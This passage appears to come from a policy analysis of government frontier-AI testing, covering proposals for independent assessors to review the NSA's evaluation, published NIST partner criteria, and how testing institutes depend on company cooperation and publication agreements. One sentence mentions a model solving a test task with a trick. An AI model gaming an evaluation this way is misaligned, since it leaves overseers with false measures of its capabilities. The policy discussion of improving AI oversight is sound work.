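### Outside assessors and published criteria

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a way to check the NSA's work without making the test public. Liu objects that the head of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error.

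Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do research for the government under long-term agreements and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorise cloud services under the FedRAMP programme. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water company could then check whether it qualifies for early access and, if rejected, ask which criterion it failed.

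The research centres would be independent of AI developers, since their agreements restrict outside work. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department would choose them and already pays them. The NSA is part of that department, so a centre might hesitate to tell the NSA that its test was bad. The centres would still be well placed to find technical mistakes, such as a task that a model can solve with a trick.

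Liu concedes that the assessors would need time and money but considers this manageable. Time would be the harder problem if they had to examine every model within the 30 days, but they could instead review the test itself twice a year and check only the models close to the threshold. A short public summary of each review would also help, because otherwise people outside government would have to trust the assessors as blindly as they now trust the NSA. NIST could publish the partner criteria more easily, and without revealing anything about the test.

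### Depending on the companies

Neither the British nor the American institute can force a company to hand over a model, but companies have cooperated with the American centre. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with testing agreements in May 2026. The British institute's access has led to more public findings. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published description of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found, but none that the American centre found. The companies write these documents themselves, and the American testers may have reported flaws privately, so the documents are better evidence of what the public learns than of which team is more skilled.

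The British institute does not always name the models it tests. Its 2025 trends report, for example, did not name the two systems whose biological safeguards it compared. Leaving out names makes it easier to keep a company's cooperation, but customers can't use the result to choose the better-protected product. In 2026 the institute named OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the company's next model when it published unfavourable results about them, so at least one company was willing to accept bad publicity. Outsiders cannot tell how many findings the institute kept to itself to preserve access.

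An AI institute can test any product on sale and any model with public weights without the company's permission, just as the US road safety agency can buy cars from a dealer, crash them into walls and publish the results. This may be one reason the American centre has published so much about Chinese models. But an institute needs a company's help to study the company's own monitoring, an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. And although Kimi K3 was already available online when the institutes tested it, the way it was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

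An institute and a company should agree on what the institute may publish before testing starts, when neither side knows the result. The agreement could set a date for a public summary and give the company two weeks to correct errors and point out details that would help attackers, but no right to veto the conclusions. The institute could also publish a yearly list of the developers that gave it access before release, and for how many days. A company that refused access would then at least have to explain why it wasn't on the list.
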